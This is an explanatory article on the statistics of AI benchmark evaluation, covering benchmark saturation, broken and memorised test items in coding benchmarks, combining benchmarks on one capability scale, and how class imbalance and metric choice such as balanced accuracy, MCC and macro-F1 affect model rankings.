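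MATH-500 has reached the point where no pattern of answers could settle the order of its leaders. A score of 99.2% on 500 problems means four errors, and 98.2% means nine. The clearest possible evidence for the better model would be that all four of its errors were on problems the other model also got wrong. The models would then disagree on five problems, and the better one would win all five. A fair coin lands the same way five times in a row, heads or tails, in one of every 16 sets of five tosses. That is a p-value of 0.0625, so the exact version of McNemar's test can't reach significance at 5%. (This assumes one attempt per problem. Averaging repeated attempts would help a little.)

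### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how common saturation is. They went through 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added others to cover scarce types, such as multilingual tests, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, number of items, answer format and other properties, along with the scores of its top five models.

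Their *saturation index* compares the gap between the first and fifth models, $s_1 - s_5$, with an estimate of its standard error:

$$S = \exp(-R^2), \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad \text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}} .$$

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation and at least 0.9 as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high.

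In a regression on all the recorded properties, age and test set size were the most consistent predictors of the index, which tended to be higher for older benchmarks and lower for larger ones. The trend with age alone was modest and wasn't statistically significant. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. These figures compare different benchmarks at one point in time and don't track how any of them changed with age.

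Several popular explanations for saturation had weaker support. After adjustment for age, heavily cited benchmarks were not clearly more saturated than others. Free-form benchmarks were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks appeared more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks did seem to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Fully synthetic benchmarks were too recent to judge.

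Surprisingly, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose test sets developers keep secret so that nobody can train on them. They rejected the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support so firm a conclusion. Even the best possible result for secrecy, with none of the four saturated, would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time.

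### What the saturation index measures

The index replaces the $n$ in the ordinary standard error with $\sqrt{n}$, which treats 1,000 items as if they were about 32, and 10,000 as if they were 100. The stated reason is that benchmark sizes vary enormously, and with the full $n$ a few huge benchmarks would have very small standard errors and so very low saturation. But a larger test does measure more precisely. Some discount is reasonable when items resemble each other, as the previous section explained, though the right discount depends on how alike they are.

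If the first model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on 1,000 items, this choice gives an index of about 0.93, or very high saturation. The full $n$ would give 0.09, which is in the study's low band.

Neither label fits this example well. The ordinary standard error of the gap is 1.28 points, so a 2-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors, which is suggestive but not significant. The bands don't correspond to a significance test under either version of the formula. Expressing the gap in ordinary standard errors is more useful, and this can be done for the five benchmarks whose figures the paper gives in full.

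| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Saturation index | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | 8.7 |

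The last two columns give the same order, and the first two benchmarks are saturated or stagnated by any standard. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, is less clear. The index puts it among the 29, yet its first and fifth models differ by 2.9 standard errors. The usual threshold of 1.96 is too lenient here because the first and fifth are the extremes of five models. Tukey's range test, which allows for this, requires about 2.7, so the difference is still significant, but only narrowly.

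More generally, an index of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of 0.6 inflated standard errors. On any benchmark with more than about 120 items, that gap can exceed 1.96 ordinary standard errors. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore still separate their first model from their fifth, but they may not be able to rank the models in between, whose gaps are smaller.

The paper includes its own sensitivity analysis:

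| Change to the index | Rank correlation with the original | Benchmarks that stay in the same band |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Test size ignored | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Full $n$ instead of its square root | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that the ordering is stable and that most moves are to a neighbouring band. That is fair for the ordering. But the headline figure of "nearly half" counts the benchmarks in two bands, so it depends on the choice to use the square root of $n$. With the full $n$, 49 of the 60 benchmarks change band.

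Part of the link between test size and saturation is also built into the formula. With the same scores of 92% and 90%, the index is 0.98 on 100 items and 0.46 on 100,000. A regression of the index on test size therefore partly reflects the formula itself. Larger tests do separate models better because their scores have smaller standard errors, but the regression adds little evidence for this. A better check would be whether the raw gaps between top models are wider on larger benchmarks.

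The second half of the definition is also a problem, because nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks and the index uses the top model's score instead. Top models with similar scores therefore automatically count as close to the ceiling, so the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench has the highest index of the five although its best models score only about 79%, which the paper describes as stagnation. The 29 benchmarks are best read as ones where the top models have similar scores, for whatever reason.

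### Wrong answer keys

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong for 5% of its items, a model that always answers correctly will score about 95%. The score a perfect model would get is sometimes called the *noise ceiling*.

A low ceiling does little damage to a paired comparison if every model fails the faulty items, because items on which the models never disagree drop out of the comparison. With 5% faulty items, detecting a fall in the true error rate from 2% to 1% takes about 2,440 items instead of 2,316. An unpaired comparison would need over 10,000, because the faulty items add variance to both scores. Faulty items do more damage to both methods when some models pass them, since passing them then reflects luck or inside knowledge.

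That seems to have happened on both of the best-known programming benchmarks. One SWE-bench Verified task requires a change to a program called pylint, but its hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation` that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't clearly specified in the description, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

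OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then described an audit of this test. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and panels of five software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

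The auditors found four kinds of fault. Some tests require implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify, and some prompts omit requirements that the tests check. Other prompts are misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one that specifies a single space where the hidden test requires two. Other tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.

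A separate audit of the entire set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's two figures also include tasks that are broken but easy to pass because their tests are undemanding. Excluding the tasks where this was the main fault lowers OpenAI's figures to about 23% and 25%, closer to the audit's range.

The best model scored 80.3%, even though about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. It passed about 587 tasks, and only about 512 are sound, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Undemanding tests probably don't explain all of these, since they were the main fault in about 30 tasks according to the agents and 69 according to the engineers. On the rest, the model must have met requirements that the prompt left out or got wrong, by following the conventions of the surrounding code, guessing or remembering the original project. A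 higher score in this range could reflect any of these as well as better programming.

### Overfitting through reuse

Long before language models, researchers worried that years of tuning on one test set would inflate scores. Accuracy fell when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets in 2019, but such tuning doesn't seem to explain the fall, because the gaps between models were wider on the new images than on the old ones. Tuning to the old test sets would tend to make the gaps narrower on the new images, because the newest models had the most opportunity to benefit from it.

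Much of the fall came from how the new images were chosen. Recht and colleagues had matched the difficulty of new and old ImageNet images by asking workers whether each image showed what its label said. Only a few workers judged each image, so some images looked clearer than they were by chance. Choosing images with high agreement favoured these, which made the new test set harder than intended. In 2020, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues corrected for this and estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained. On this evidence, repeated use of a test set was a minor cause of inflated scores in image recognition.

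The lesson only partly applies to language models. Researchers who tuned image models saw only a score, whereas a language model may have been trained on the test items and their solutions. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. OpenAI also found signs that models were more likely to solve tasks that were in their training data.

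Exposure to test answers can hide a real difference between models if they have all memorised the same answers, or create a false one if only some have. Documented faults, including exposure, wrong labels and unstable scoring, affect 40 of the 60 benchmarks in the saturation study. Those 40 were more saturated than the other 20. They were also 21 months older on average, and researchers have had longer to find their faults, so it's unclear how much the faults contributed to saturation.

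### Recovering a ranking

The usual response to saturation is a harder test, which works for a time. Top models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam were still widely spread in the saturation study, and the highest score that Artificial Analysis listed for it in August 2026 was 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5. But SWE-Bench Pro went from hard to nearly saturated in only eight months, and its faults suggest that difficult items are also difficult to write correctly. Regular updates don't guarantee that a benchmark will avoid saturation either, since LiveBench refreshes its questions and still has one of the highest saturation scores.

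Another approach is to keep the questions easy but set a stricter standard for the answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 544 prompts that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, each made up of a seed question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five leading models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then tested 18 models several times on each prompt.

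Humanity's First Exam is nearly saturated when scored by accuracy on a single attempt, with the top five models between 96% and 98%. A second measure is how often a model succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family. On that measure, the same five models ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, a spread of about 12 points instead of 2. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader.

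Some of this widening is arithmetic. If a model answers correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row 92% of the time. For a model that is correct 96% of the time, this falls to 85%. The gap grows from 2 points to 7 without adding any information about either model. The noise also grows, because a consistency score is based on only 136 families instead of 544 prompts.

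By a rough calculation that assumes independent errors, the 2-point gap is about 1.9 standard errors and the 12-point gap about 2.9. Resolution therefore improves much less than the spread, which grows sixfold. With 136 families, the minimum detectable effect for models at this level is about 12 points, or 8 with a correlation of 0.5. The test can therefore distinguish the first of the five models from the last, but usually not two neighbours in the ranking.

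Kelly and colleagues designed the test to measure reliability, so the new ranking doesn't necessarily put the most capable model first. Measuring reliability is useful in itself, for instance to a company that wants to automate a task and can't check every answer. The results also show that a single-attempt score of 98% is weak evidence that a task is solved.

A third remedy needs no new questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined existing scores from 38 benchmarks into a single scale. The work was a collaboration between the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

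$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} ,$$

where the $e$ in the second formula is the mathematical constant 2.718, not an error rate. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise from there. The curve also describes the effect of a ceiling. A small gain in capability raises the score about 13 times as much at 50% as at 98%.

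Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on one scale. Suppose an old model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model on the medium benchmark and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark show how far apart the models are, and their other scores show how much easier or harder the other two benchmarks are. With enough overlaps, one can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, about a fifth of all possible combinations of model and benchmark, and chose the values that minimised the squared prediction errors. Since only differences between capabilities and difficulties matter, they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

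On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. As a check, the researchers compared these capability scores with a separate measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with 75% for GPQA-Diamond scores alone.

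The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which the paper acknowledges is false. Its prediction errors show where the assumption fails. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Two models with the same capability score may therefore be good at different things. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also uncertain, and probably too high, because almost every model had scored near the bottom of the curve.

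Stitching benchmarks together works best for models that are far apart. It can place GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale even though the tests that suited GPT-4 are too easy for GPT-5. But the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress, and o3 and Grok 4 were tied at 2.51. The method also fits scores by ordinary least squares, which gives a score on 30 items the same weight as one on 10,000. Ranking o3 against Grok 4 still requires many items that both models sometimes get wrong.

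## Label balance: how a dominant class hides differences between models

A benchmark can hide a difference between models even if it has plenty of items and no model scores near the maximum. In the 300-item example, Model B correctly answers 70% of the items whose answer is "no" and Model A answers 50%, but B's overall lead is 4 points because those items make up only a fifth of the benchmark.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

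The items that share a correct answer form a *class*. Let $\pi_k$ be class $k$'s share of the test items, and let $r_k$ be the model's accuracy within that class, also called its *recall*. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_k \pi_k\, r_k .$$

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give the two-class version of this identity. Model A scores $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 86\%$. Subtracting one model's accuracy from another's gives the gap between them:

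$$\text{gap} = \sum_k \pi_k\,(r_k^B - r_k^A) .$$

If two models differ on only one class, their overall gap is their difference on that class multiplied by the class's share of the items. For A and B, that is a fifth of 20 points, or 4 points. If only 1% of the items had the answer no, the same two models would be 0.2 points apart. Detecting that gap would take about 199,000 items by the sample-size formula given earlier, if the models' errors were independent.

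Differences on two classes can also cancel. Suppose Model C answers yes more often than Model A, and gets all 240 yes items right but only 18 of the 60 no items. Its total is 258, the same as A's, so a leaderboard would show a tie. C is 5 points better than A on the yes items and 20 points worse on the no items, but these differences cancel because there are four times as many yes items.

The same formula gives the majority-class baseline. Suppose a rule gives answer $k$ with probability $q_k$ whatever the question is. Its accuracy within class $k$ is $q_k$, so its expected score is $\sum_k \pi_k q_k$. This is a weighted average of the class shares, so it can't exceed the largest share, and always giving the most common answer reaches that maximum. In the example, always answering yes scores 80%, answering yes at random 80% of the time scores 68%, and tossing a coin scores 50%.

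*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) recommends comparing a model's errors with those of a baseline that always gives the best constant answer. Model A's error rate is 14% and the baseline's is 20%, so A removes 30% of the baseline's errors, while B removes half. Reporting the two scores this way is more informative, but a useful model can still score below the baseline when one class is rare. Baygin and colleagues construct a screening test for 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the condition. The model finds 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900, so its accuracy is 94.9%, compared with 99.0% for a rule that never flags anyone.

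### The same models on a balanced test

Now suppose 150 of the 300 items are labeled yes and 150 are labeled no, and each model is as accurate within each class as before.

| | 240 yes, 60 no | 150 yes, 150 no |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 86% | 72.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 82.5% |
| Model C | 86% | 65% |
| Always answering yes | 80% | 50% |
| B's lead over A | 4 points | 10 points |
| Items needed to detect that lead (independent errors) | 1,032 | 270 |

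The scores fall even though the models are no worse and the items are no harder. The 300-item test was much too small to detect B's lead reliably, but it is now large enough. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the number of items needed falls from 522 to about 137. A was tied with C and now leads it by 7.5 points.

Balancing the labels can also shrink the gap between two models. A hypothetical Model D matches A on the no items, at 50%, but gets only 75% of the yes items right. D scores 70% on the skewed test, 16 points behind A, and 62.5% on the balanced test, only 10 points behind. If the models' errors are independent, the number of items needed to separate them rises from about 101 on the skewed test to about 340 on the balanced one.

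The general rule follows from the formula for the gap. If the rare class has share $p$, and B leads A by $\Delta_{\text{rare}}$ on that class and $\Delta_{\text{common}}$ on the other, then balancing changes the overall lead by

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p\right)\left(\Delta_{\text{rare}} - \Delta_{\text{common}}\right).$$

Balancing therefore widens B's lead only if B leads by more on the rare class than on the common one. This is likely when models have learned to favour the common answer, because they then do well on the common class and can improve mostly on the rare one.

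### Metrics designed for skewed data

It is often impractical to collect more items of the rare class, and researchers change the metric instead. *Balanced accuracy* is the plain average of the recalls. With $K$ classes,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k .$$

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that this is what accuracy would be if all classes had the same share and the recalls stayed the same. On the original skewed items, it is therefore 72.5% for A and 82.5% for B.

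*Macro-F1* also takes account of *precision*, the share of a model's answers of one kind that are right. When Model A says no, it is right 30 times out of 42, so its precision for no is 71.4%. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision $P_k$ and recall, and macro-F1 is usually the average of these scores:

$$F_{1,k} = \frac{2 P_k r_k}{P_k + r_k}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k F_{1,k} .$$

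*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Let $p_e$ be the accuracy expected if the model gave each answer as often as it does now, but without regard to the item. For A, which says yes 86% of the time, $p_e = 0.8 \times 0.86 + 0.2 \times 0.14 = 0.716$. Kappa is then

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - p_e}{1 - p_e} .$$

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the correct answers and the model's answers, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. Chicco and Jurman, two of its main advocates, and Ferrer, one of its critics, both analyse the two-class version. If $q$ is the share of items to which the model answers yes, it can be written as

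$$\text{MCC} = \sqrt{\frac{\pi_{\text{yes}}\,\pi_{\text{no}}}{q(1-q)}}\;\big(r_{\text{yes}} + r_{\text{no}} - 1\big) .$$

Kappa and MCC are 1 for a perfect model and average 0 for random guessing. The metrics on the 240 yes and 60 no items are as follows.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Model C | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.800 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.725 | 0.825 | 0.650 | 0.500 |
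| Macro-F1 | 0.752 | 0.838 | 0.691 | 0.444 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.507 | 0.675 | 0.407 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.519 | 0.677 | 0.505 | 0 by convention |

The MCC of the always-yes rule is undefined because its denominator contains $q(1-q)$, which is zero. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, set it to 0, which is the limit when the empty cells of the table of answers are given a small positive value that shrinks to zero.

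B scores higher than A on every metric, as it should, since B is better on one class and equal on the other. The always-yes rule is far behind on all four alternatives. The alternatives differ on C, which is 7.5 points behind A on balanced accuracy but almost level with A on MCC.

### The dispute over which metric to use

Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC over accuracy and F1 for all two-class problems. Their case against the F1 score of a single class is strong, because that score leaves out correct answers on the other class and depends on which class the researcher calls positive. Baygin and colleagues give an example in which swapping the class names changes F1 from 0.727 to 0.984, while MCC stays at 0.715.

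The case against balanced accuracy is more contentious. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, describe a model that gets 90,000 of 100,000 positive items right and 9 of 10 negative ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.90, but only nine of its 10,009 negative answers were correct, which brings its MCC down to 0.03. They conclude that MCC should be the default because it is high only if recall and precision are high for both classes.

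But the low MCC can also be read as mostly a result of the dataset's label balance. The model recognises 90% of each class, although the figure for negatives rests on only ten items, and its negative answers are unreliable because negatives are so scarce. Chicco and colleagues accept much of this. They give a second example in which one classifier has recalls of 70% on both classes of a balanced dataset, and another has recalls of 80% on both classes of a dataset with 5% positives. The second classifier has the higher recalls but the lower MCC, 0.3 against 0.4. They therefore advise against using MCC to compare classifiers tested on different datasets or to measure how close a model is to guessing.

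In one thought experiment about guessing, students copy a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the answers to a yes/no exam and guess the rest. *Youden's J*, defined as $r_{\text{yes}} + r_{\text{no}} - 1$, where $r_{\text{yes}}$ and $r_{\text{no}}$ are the fractions of yes and no questions answered correctly, recovers the copied fraction whatever the mix of yes and no, but the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) does not. Balanced accuracy equals $(J+1)/2$, so the mix doesn't affect it either.

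Ferrer's objection applies even on a single dataset. The square root in the MCC formula grows as a model's answers become more lopsided, so if two models have the same balanced accuracy, the one with more lopsided answers gets the higher MCC. In one of Ferrer's examples, with 500 items in each class, a model that makes 225 errors on each class has an MCC of 0.10, while a model that makes 450 errors on one class and none on the other has an MCC of 0.23. This explains why MCC barely penalises Model C, which answers yes to 94% of the items. Opitz adds that under some circumstances an extra error can raise a model's kappa or MCC. *On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (2020) rejects MCC for skewed data altogether.

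Balanced accuracy has a more direct justification when the thing under test is a judge of other models' answers. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider a judge that flags unsafe responses. If two models truly differ by $\Delta x$ in how often they are unsafe, the judge will on average report a difference of

$$\Delta y = (r_{\text{unsafe}} + r_{\text{safe}} - 1)\,\Delta x = J\,\Delta x .$$

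A judge with Model A's recalls would shrink a 10-point difference to 4.5 points, and one with Model B's recalls would shrink it to 6.5. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulated judges' error rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so many were worse than guessing, and the exact percentages probably don't carry over to real judges. The formula does carry over if a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades.

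Two different metrics are called macro-F1. One averages the classes' F1 scores, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes their harmonic mean. For Model A the two metrics give 0.752 and 0.760, a negligible difference. But Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the second can exceed the first by up to 0.5, and that the two can rank models differently. In one of their examples, a classifier gets 200 of 10,200 items right and scores 0.02 on the first metric but 0.505 on the second. They recommend the first because the second rewards models whose errors all go in one direction.

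This confusion affects real competitions. Opitz examined 42 papers on recent shared tasks, which are language-processing competitions, and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. One competing team reported developing its system without knowing that the organisers used a different version of macro-F1. The choice of metric can also affect the top rankings. In a 2017 task on classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the organisers ranked systems by balanced accuracy, and the system with the highest plain accuracy came fifth.

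Balanced accuracy seems the best single metric for ranking models on a benchmark whose label balance is mostly accidental. It is easy to interpret, it doesn't change with the class shares, and its baseline is always $1/K$. Precision matters more to people who will act on a model's answers, but they need the precision at the class frequencies they will encounter, and no metric on a benchmark with arbitrary shares gives them that.

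### Sixty no items remain sixty

On the skewed items, balanced accuracy shows B ahead by 10 points, the same gap as on the balanced test. The metric corrects the size of the gap but adds no evidence about the "no" items.

The standard error formula for accuracy also applies to each recall, with the number of items in the class, $n_k$, in place of $n$. Combining the recalls gives the standard error of balanced accuracy:

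$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{r_k(1-r_k)}{n_k}} .$$

The smallest class usually contributes most of the sum. For Model A, the 240 yes items contribute 0.0002 and the 60 no items contribute 0.0042. The standard error is 3.3 points, compared with 2.2 on the balanced test. Adding another thousand yes items would only reduce it to 3.2.

The table compares the options for detecting B's lead over A, assuming that the number of items in each class is fixed and that the models' errors are independent within each class. These assumptions remove some noise that the earlier calculation included, so the first row needs 824 items rather than 1,032.

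| Test and metric | B's lead | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 yes and 60 no, accuracy | 4 points | 2.4 points | 1.7 | 824 |
| 240 yes and 60 no, balanced accuracy | 10 points | 4.5 points | 2.2 | 475 |
| 150 yes and 150 no, either metric | 10 points | 3.0 points | 3.3 | 218 |

Changing the metric helps somewhat. Plain accuracy gives most of its weight to the yes items, which add only noise because A and B are equally good on them. Balanced accuracy reduces their weight. But comparing the models on the 60 no items alone gives a difference of 2.3 standard errors, the most that any reweighting of this test can achieve. With these figures, a significant result would appear in about 39% of draws with accuracy, 61% with balanced accuracy and 91% with a balanced test.

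When a class is very rare, even a very large test can give an imprecise score. The screening model above has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, but the standard error is 2.0 points because only 100 of the 10,000 people have the condition. A balanced test of about 260 people would be equally precise. In *Never mind the metrics*, Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers spend too much effort choosing between metrics and too little on this uncertainty, which only more data can reduce.

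In one example, Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 are unsafe. Judge A finds 63 of the unsafe responses and Judge B finds 47, but B wrongly flags fewer safe ones. B therefore has higher accuracy (90% to 85%), even though A has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). Collot and colleagues describe A as the correct choice. However, the gap in balanced accuracy is only about 1.7 standard errors if the judges' errors are independent. Their errors are probably correlated, which would strengthen the result, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm this.

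The problem can get worse with more than two classes. In a three-class test, a class with 5% of the items still gets a third of the weight, and Collot and colleagues warn that a few rare or badly labelled items can then make the score volatile.

### Should a benchmark be balanced?

The argument for an even split has four premises:

1. A benchmark is meant to show which model has more of some ability.
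2. Having the ability means recognising each class, so every class deserves equal weight.
3. The class shares in a collected dataset are largely an accident of how people collected it.
4. For a given number of items, an even split measures the equally weighted score well and doesn't reward a model for favouring one answer.

Good evidence supports the claim that class shares are accidental. Chicco and colleagues point out that in many medical datasets, the share of sick people depends on how many healthy controls the doctors happened to recruit. The yes/no datasets described at the start vary in the same way, from 62% to 80% yes.

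A test is most precise when the number of items in each class is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores in that class, so a class whose scores vary more should get more items than an even split would give it. For comparing A and B, the ideal test has about 69% of its items labeled "no" and needs 191 items, compared with 218 for an even split. Test designers rarely know these standard deviations in advance, but with two classes an even split never has more than twice the smallest possible variance.

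Favouring one answer doesn't raise the expected score on an evenly split yes/no test. A rule that ignores the question and answers yes with probability $q$ scores $\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)$ on average, which is 50% for every $q$.

Opponents of balancing mostly reject the first two premises. They argue that people want to know how often a model will be right on the questions they have. If 80% of those questions have the answer yes, A will be right 86% of the time, and its balanced score of 72.5% describes a mix of questions that its users will never meet. A balanced score can also make a model look better than it is, which can be dangerous. The screening model scores 87.5%, but only 80 of the 575 people it flags have the condition. Baygin and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that recognises 80% of positives and 90% of negatives. When half the cases are positive, 88.9%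 of its positive answers are right, but when one case in a thousand is positive, only 0.8% are right.

Ferrer shows that balanced accuracy in effect penalizes each error in inverse proportion to how common the item's class is in the test. In the example, an error on a no item counts four times as much as one on a yes item. That may be right for a safety filter, where missing a rare violation is worse than a false alarm. Plain accuracy is the better choice for someone who expects 80% yes questions and minds all errors equally.

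The disagreement is mainly about what the score is for. A hospital about to deploy a screening model knows roughly how common the condition is among its patients, and it should test at that frequency or adjust its results to match. A public leaderboard has no such frequency to match, because its readers have many different uses in mind. They all want to know which model is better at the task. Opitz recommends comparing the class shares in the test with those expected in use, and relying more on metrics that treat classes equally when the expected shares are less certain. By that standard, a general benchmark should be balanced, and its results should include the accuracy for each class so that readers can calculate the score for their own use.

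### Converting between class shares

Suppose a test has class shares $\pi_k$ and a reader wants the accuracy at shares $w_k$. There is no need to collect new items or discard old ones. The reader can combine the published recalls with the new shares:

$$\text{accuracy at shares } w = \sum_k w_k\, r_k .$$

This is equivalent to weighting each item in class $k$ by $w_k/\pi_k$. Reweighting the balanced test to 80% yes gives Model A an accuracy of $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 86\%$, as before. Balanced accuracy is the special case in which all the $w_k$ are equal.

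Testing with several different shares of unsafe responses shows how much a ranking depends on that share. Judge B above is more accurate than judge A when fewer than about 27% of responses are unsafe, and less accurate when more are. A developer who expects 8% of responses to be unsafe and considers both kinds of error equally bad has a good reason to pick B.

The price of reweighting is noise. The variance of the converted score is

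$$\text{variance} = \sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{r_k(1-r_k)}{n_k} ,$$

so a class with few items and a large weight contributes a lot. The table shows the cost for two classes, assuming that the model's recall is the same in both. The last column gives the number of items that would be equally informative if the test had the wanted shares from the start.

| Share of yes in the test | Share of yes wanted | Variance multiplied by | 300 items are worth |
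|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 1.56 | 192 |
| 99% | 50% | 25.3 | 12 |
| 50% | 80% | 1.36 | 221 |
| 50% | 99% | 1.96 | 153 |

Converting results from a balanced test to any other label shares at most doubles the variance. Converting from a skewed test to equal shares can increase it without limit, because the rare class may have hardly any items. This is another reason to use balanced tests, since their results can be reported at equal shares or converted to others. In the example, Model A's accuracy at 80% "yes" has a standard error of 1.6 points when converted from the balanced test and 1.7 when measured on the test with 80% "yes" items, because the balanced test's extra "no" items reduce the largest source of noise.

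People sometimes balance a skewed test by deleting items from the common class. Keeping only 60 of the 240 yes items would raise the standard error of B's 10-point lead from 4.5 to 4.8 points, so deletion is slightly less precise than reweighting and has no advantage over it. Copying the no items four times is no better than reweighting either, because the copies add no information.

Precision at very low frequencies is harder to estimate from a small balanced test. The screening model wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If researchers measured that rate on only 150 healthy people, its standard error would be 1.8 points. At a frequency of 1%, precision (the share of flagged people who have the condition) would then range from about 11% to 20% within one standard error. A more reliable estimate requires testing many more healthy people, even if that makes the test unbalanced.

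Reweighting also assumes that the model's recall on each class stays the same when the class shares change. This holds if the test items in each class resemble those met in use and the model doesn't adjust its answers to the class mix. The first condition often fails. For example, if a hospital's healthy controls are young volunteers, they may be easier to recognise as healthy than the older patients in a screening programme. The test would then overstate the model's accuracy on healthy people, whatever weights are used.

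## Models that scored well by learning which answers are common

A model can score well by guessing even on a test whose labels are evenly balanced overall. Suppose half the questions begin "Is there a", and the answer to 90% of these is yes. The other half begin "Is it", and the answer to 90% of these is no. Always answering yes scores 50%, but a model that has learned both patterns scores 90% without reading the rest of the question. Researchers call a feature like these opening words a *shortcut*, because a model can use it to predict the correct answer without having the ability that the benchmark is meant to test.

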